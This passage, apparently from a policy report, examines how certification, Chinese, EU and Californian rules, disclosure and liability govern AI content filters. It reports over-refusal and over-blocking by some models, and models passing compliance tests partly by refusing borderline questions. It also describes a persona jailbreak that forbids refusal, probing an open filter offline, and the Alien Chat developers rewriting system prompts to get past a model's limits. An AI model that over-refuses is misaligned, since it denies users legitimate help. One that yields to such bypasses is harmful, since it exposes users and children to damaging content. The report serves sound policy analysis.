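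Companies can already buy certificates for AI. The best known certifies compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. An auditor checks that the company has, for instance, assigned responsibility for its AI systems, assessed their risks and effects on people, and set up a process for correcting problems. The standard doesn't set a maximum share of harmful requests that a filter may miss.

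A deployer could therefore have a well-run process and a permissive filter. It could probably keep its certificate after raising its filter's threshold if it had considered the risk, recorded its reasons and had the right manager approve the change. The standard is meant to cover everything from hospital software to recipe apps, so this isn't a fault in it, but a customer who takes the certificate as evidence of a strict filter is mistaken.

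The company being certified also chooses and pays the certifier, as it does for ISO 27001, the older information security standard that Delve's clients often bought together with SOC 2. National accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers, but Probo complains that these bodies have tolerated "certificate mills" for ISO 27001. The AI standard does not remove the incentive that would produce such mills.

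AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), comes closer to testing a filter. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched it in 2025. It combines technical tests with a review of the procedures of the company seeking certification. At least every quarter, testers try to make the agent produce harmful answers, leak data or take actions it shouldn't. If the agent's filter lets too much through, some of these attacks should succeed.

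Even so, AIUC-1 tests the agent as a whole. An agent can pass because its model refuses most harmful requests, as the model in Karne's test did, while its filter adds almost nothing. That is fine for the user unless the deployer later switches to a model that refuses less. A deployer could also loosen its filter the day after a test and run it that way for almost three months, unless it had to report the change.

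The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for the agents it certifies. This could be a better safeguard than a licence, because an insurer that accepts a badly protected agent has to pay when something goes wrong. The certifier then bears some of the loss, whereas Delve's auditors bore none unless somebody sued them. But the insurer pays only for covered losses that somebody can trace to the agent. It loses nothing if a homework helper gives a child dangerous advice and nobody makes a claim.

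## Minimum standards, disclosure and liability for filters

A government can set error limits itself instead of leaving safety tests to private certifiers. China has come closest to this, with numerical thresholds for both harmful answers and needless refusals. The European Union and California impose vaguer duties, and some US states have sued.

### China's limits on both kinds of error

Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China file their models with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, lists the tests they should run before filing. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the main figures (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China,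 *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025).

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| List of sensitive keywords | At least 10,000, updated weekly |
| Test questions for the model's answers | At least 2,000, covering 31 kinds of risk |
| Answers free of those risks | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | It refuses at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more |
| Questions the model should answer | It refuses at most 5% of a sample of 300 or more |

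The 31 risks include discrimination and breaches of privacy, but also incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image, so the standard enforces political censorship along with ordinary safety. A company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics, because the questions it should answer cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* says the 5% ceiling is meant to prevent such avoidance.

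The limits are less strict than they appear. The 2024 document required the two refusal rates but only recommended the 10,000 keywords. In the 2025 standard, the refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference", and the main text has only a general instruction to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer the rest. Companies also write their own test questions. A model that refuses 93% of prohibited questions overall would pass on a sample of 300 about one time in ten, so a company that tried five samples would have a roughly 40% chance of passing at least once.

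The figures also apply to the model, not the filter. Both documents define model-generated content as the model's original output, before any other processing, so an output filter shouldn't count towards the 90%. Companies must separately use keywords, classifiers or similar tools to detect prohibited input, but neither document sets an error rate for those tools, so a company could meet every figure in the table with a poor filter.

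The TC260 document also requires deployers that build on another company's model to use one that the regulator has on file. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed national filing by the end of 2025, and that local regulators had registered another 435 applications or functions. Putting duties on both providers and deployers should make it harder for providers to leave safety to deployers, as providers do in Laufer and colleagues' model of weak floors.

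### Evidence on compliance

*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,303 questions in Chinese. Three AI judges decided whether the answers complied, after legal experts had corrected a sample of their verdicts. Five of the 11 non-Chinese models met the threshold. Claude 4.5 complied on 98.3% of questions and the Chinese model Qwen3 on 98.0%, while Yi-34B, a Chinese model that predates the 2024 document, complied on 73.2%.

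Several foreign models also did well, so a high score is weak evidence that Chinese regulation made a model safer. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was widest on political and constitutional questions and narrow on commercial ones. Some models scored well largely by refusing borderline questions. The study doesn't test the 5% ceiling, because it has no separate set of questions that a model should answer.

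Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked language models 145 political questions. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of them, while the Llama and GPT models refused less than 3%. The standard would count some of those questions as prohibited, so the refusals don't prove that anyone exceeded the ceiling. Pan and Xu also caution that they haven't shown regulation caused the difference.

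In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed only the country in a political request. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional, a difference that general caution can't explain. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the aim was peaceful support for the government.

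The models in that study also refused some criticism that had nothing to do with organising. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company will block more than it has to if it risks punishment for leaving prohibited content up but not for removing too much. The 5% ceiling should discourage excessive blocking, but it covers only the questions the company has put on its own list.

Filters in live services are less reliable than the rules might suggest. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues sent five Chinese chatbots 80 sensitive queries, each in English and two forms of written Chinese (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). Four of the chatbots had input filters that consistently blocked the same queries. The output filters were much less consistent, and some acted so late that the user's browser had already received nearly the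 whole answer.

Companies may also be preparing for the test instead of making their products safer. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes agencies that coach companies through the test. If models had learned only to recognise the usual questions, they should fail when the questions are reworded. When Cui and colleagues told models to adopt a dangerous persona and forbade them to refuse, compliance fell from 97% to 91% for Chinese models and from 89% to 61% for the others. This suggests that the Chinese models had learned more than a list of questions.

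The Chinese government enforces some of its rules. *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that the authorities removed 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content in three months. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the regulator can take down services that haven't filed, and app stores have to check compliance before listing an app. But according to a note with the English translation of the 2025 standard, the government may not be able to enforce the stricter parts, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese AI companies.

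### What a cap on each error would do

If a regulator capped both errors in the worked example at the start, a 20% cap on missed harm would exclude the permissive filter, and a 3% cap on false blocks would exclude the strict one.

A deployer subject to both caps has to find a third filter. The table adds two hypothetical filters and shows the combined monthly cost to all parties for the original product and for a recipe app that gets a tenth as many harmful requests.

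| Filter | Harm missed | Harmless blocked | Allowed under both caps | Total cost, original product | Total cost, recipe app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10% | 5% | No | $6,495 | $2,900 |
| Permissive | 40% | 1% | No | $16,499 | $2,100 |
| Just within the caps | 20% | 3% | Yes | $9,497 | $2,300 |
| More accurate | 10% | 3% | Yes | $5,497 | $1,900 |

The caps work well if the more accurate filter exists and the deployer can afford it. If that filter doesn't exist, the deployer of the original product has to replace the strict filter with one that costs everyone $3,000 more. The recipe app loses the permissive filter, which was the better choice for it. A regulator could reduce both problems by setting different caps for different kinds of product. China's standard does this to a small extent by letting a specialised model refuse questions outside its field.

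A cap on false blocks is most useful where the penalties for missed harm are severe, as in China. Elsewhere, deployers already lose money when they block harmless requests, so a cap on missed harm alone may be enough.

### Duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer" differently from this report. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes providers as the developers of AI systems and deployers as their users. Under the Act, a toy maker that sells a talking bear under its own name would normally be the provider, even though it rents the model from someone else.

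The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the part of the Act that bears most directly on filters, a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

A company breaks the ban if it sells a system intended to produce such images. It also breaks the ban if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them with the system and the company has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. An explanatory passage lists prompt guardrails and content filters among the possible safeguards. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

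That wording sets no error rate, so the standard rises as filters improve, whereas a fixed percentage can go out of date. But a company can't know in advance whether a filter that misses 5% is good enough, and two national authorities could disagree about it, much as state and federal bank examiners did.

A business that only uses someone else's system has a much lighter duty. It breaks the ban only if it uses the system in order to make the prohibited images. Generating them by accident doesn't break the ban, and neither does lawful use of a system that lacks the required safeguards. A business that picked a system for its weak filter would therefore comply with this rule as long as it used the system for some other purpose.

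Orrick reports that the Act's broader duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, have been postponed from August 2026 to December 2027. Most general chatbots fall outside that list anyway.

### Duties in California

SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), places duties on the operator, meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state. A companion chatbot is one that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Customer service bots and most voice assistants are exempt.

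The operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to a crisis line, and publish its details. For users it knows are minors, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the child to engage in sexual conduct. The teddy bear Kumma explained sexual practices in words, which might not have broken that rule.

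From July 2027, operators must report every year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. A rise in this number could mean the filter got better, the service gained users, or more users were in distress. To tell these apart, the state would also need the number of users and an estimate of how many people in distress the chatbot missed. An earlier version of the bill required outside audits, but amendments replaced them with self-reporting and the bill lost some supporters, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

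A later bill on children's safety would bring audits back. The version that the committee considered in July 2026 provides for yearly independent audits and penalties of up to $15,000 per child for an intentional violation (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). The audit reports would go to the attorney general and stay confidential, so parents couldn't use them to compare chatbots.

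| | China's 2025 standard | EU ban on intimate images | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duty | Any company offering generative AI to the public | The company that puts the system on the market | The operator of the chatbot |
| Does it fix an error rate for the filter? | No, only for the model | No | No |
| Must anyone name the filter? | No, but users must get a summary of the "components" used | No | No, but the operator must publish details of its protocol |

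### What a useful disclosure would contain

An operator in California could publish a protocol that says only that it uses "advanced safety technology". A school choosing a homework helper would learn almost nothing from this. The next table is an invented example of a disclosure that would help the school.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Filter and version | ExampleGuard 2.1, on both requests and answers |
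| Thresholds | 0.4 for sexual content and self-harm, 0.6 for insults |
| Harmful requests missed | 8% in English, 15% in Tamil |
| Harmless requests blocked | 2% in English, 6% in Tamil |
| Test | By an outside laboratory, through the live product, on 3 October |
| Changes | 14 October: threshold for insults raised from 0.6 to 0.7 |

The filter's name and threshold don't show how strict it is, because a threshold of 0.6 can be strict in one filter and permissive in another. The error rates are more useful if the tests resemble the product's real traffic, since the same filter can do well in one test and badly in another. The dates let the school see whether the deployer loosened the filter after the test, in which case the results may no longer hold. They would also reveal a change by the provider, such as an update that makes the filter rate the same message as less harmful.

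Existing software formats could carry much of this disclosure. A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. CycloneDX, a format from the security non-profit OWASP, has covered machine-learning models since 2023. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added a section for AI in 2024, with fields for a model's test results and the threshold used in testing. A deployer could list its filter in the bill of materials as another model. But the deployer may run the filter at a different threshold from the one tested, and it can change a setting without issuing a new list.

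A deployer can also lie about what it runs. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI systems in use. Fifteen already have commercial technology behind them, but their readiness depends on the deployer's cooperation. One threat he considers is a deployer that misstates which model it runs. Public sources disagreed about which model Kumma used after it returned to sale, and a false statement about its filter would have been even harder to detect. Someone therefore has to test the live product from outside, at least occasionally.

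### Who would use the information

Disclosure can help attackers. If a deployer names an open filter, an attacker can download it and try thousands of wordings in private until one gets through. But secrecy may protect less than deployers hope. Ablove and colleagues worked out where five companies had placed their filters just by examining the traffic between the chatbots and a browser. To reduce the risk from disclosure, a deployer could publish the error rates and dates, and give the exact version and thresholds only to a regulator or a large customer.

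The other objection to disclosure is that some users want the laxest service. If New York published each garage's pass rate, drivers with polluting cars could find the garages most likely to pass them. A list of chatbots by strictness could likewise help someone find one that would assist with a crime. Such users can already try several services or look for advertisements for models that don't refuse requests, so a list would save them some effort but wouldn't create the demand. It would help most when the reader is the person who needs protection, or a parent or school acting for them.

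Restaurant hygiene grades come close to that ideal. In 1998 Los Angeles County began to grade restaurants A, B or C after each inspection, and restaurants had to display the grade where customers could see it. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that diners responded to the grades, with revenue rising by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and falling by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%.

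The last result hasn't held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began. Admissions then also fell in neighbouring counties, which hadn't changed their grading. The grades may have changed where people ate and how restaurants prepared for inspections without reducing illness.

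Grades can also lose their meaning. In San Diego, which has graded restaurants for decades, nearly every restaurant gets an A. If 99% of filters were labeled "safe", the label would be just as useless to a school choosing between them, which is a reason to publish the error rates themselves.

Even the change in diners' behaviour depended on conditions that often don't hold for chatbots. Diners saw the grade at the door, could walk to another restaurant and would themselves get sick from bad food. A parent buying a chatbot toy online may never see a disclosure on the maker's website. Disclosure should work better for a school district that compares several products before signing a contract, but it would do little for people harmed by what someone else asks a chatbot.

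### Liability and the share of harm borne

Liability can protect those people by making the deployer pay for harm to outsiders. In the worked example, the deployer preferred the strict filter once each additional harmful request cost it more than $3.33, or about 17% of the damage. If each successful claim cost $1,000, the smallest award under SB 243, about one successful claim for every 300 additional harmful requests would reach that threshold.

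SB 243, however, lets people sue only over an injury that results from a violation of the law, and the main violation is running a chatbot without the required protocol. An operator that has published a protocol but whose filter lets harmful content through may have broken no rule, and would then not owe the $1,000.

State governments have begun to sue under other laws. Several sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't.

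If the states win, other companies will have more reason to fear the harm their filters miss. But a claim that a company misled the public depends on what the company promised, so a deployer could lower its risk either by improving its filter or by saying less about it. FoloToy, for example, had never claimed on its website to have robust safeguards. A legal duty to disclose would prevent deployers from lowering their risk by saying less.

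OpenAI is both the deployer and the provider of ChatGPT, so the suits also can't settle which of the two should pay. The roles are more clearly separate in a Shanghai criminal case against the makers of Alien Chat, a companion app they built on another company's overseas model. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that the app had 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid. The court sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and found obscene material in 3,618, or 29%.

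According to The Star, a court found that the makers of a chatbot app with thousands of paying customers had got around the model's ethical limits by rewriting its system prompts, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model. *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (Cao, 2026) reports that the developer got four years in prison and the operator 18 months, and that the case was still under appeal in April 2026. The court did not punish the model's supplier. The developer's lawyer denies that his client meant to make a pornographic chatbot. If the court is right, this is one of the few documented cases of a deployer deliberately loosening a model's safeguards.

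Tsoy's result that the division of existing liability doesn't matter depends on the two companies bargaining over the fee. A toy maker that signs up with an email address and a credit card pays the same price as everyone else, whatever filter it uses. If only the provider were liable, the toy maker would gain nothing from a stricter filter. The provider would probably respond with a filter that no customer could loosen. Its false blocks would most hurt deployers with unusual but legitimate products.

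Making only the deployer liable fails when the deployer is small. A company with $100,000 in assets that causes $2 million of damage can pay 5% of it. That is well below 17%, so the company might not choose the strict filter even if the law made it liable for all the damage. Compulsory insurance would help, as would making the provider pay what the deployer can't.

Liability can also be too high. If the recipe app had to pay more than about 167% of the damage, for instance through punitive awards, it would switch to the strict filter even though that filter's additional false blocks cost more than the additional harm it prevents. Liu and colleagues' explanation for over-blocking in China would then apply to American companies too.

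It would be reasonable to hold each company liable for the settings it controls. The deployer would pay if it had loosened or removed a filter, and the provider would pay if its default was too weak for a use it knew about. Courts would need to know who changed what and when, so they could use the same dated record of changes that helps a school choose a homework helper.
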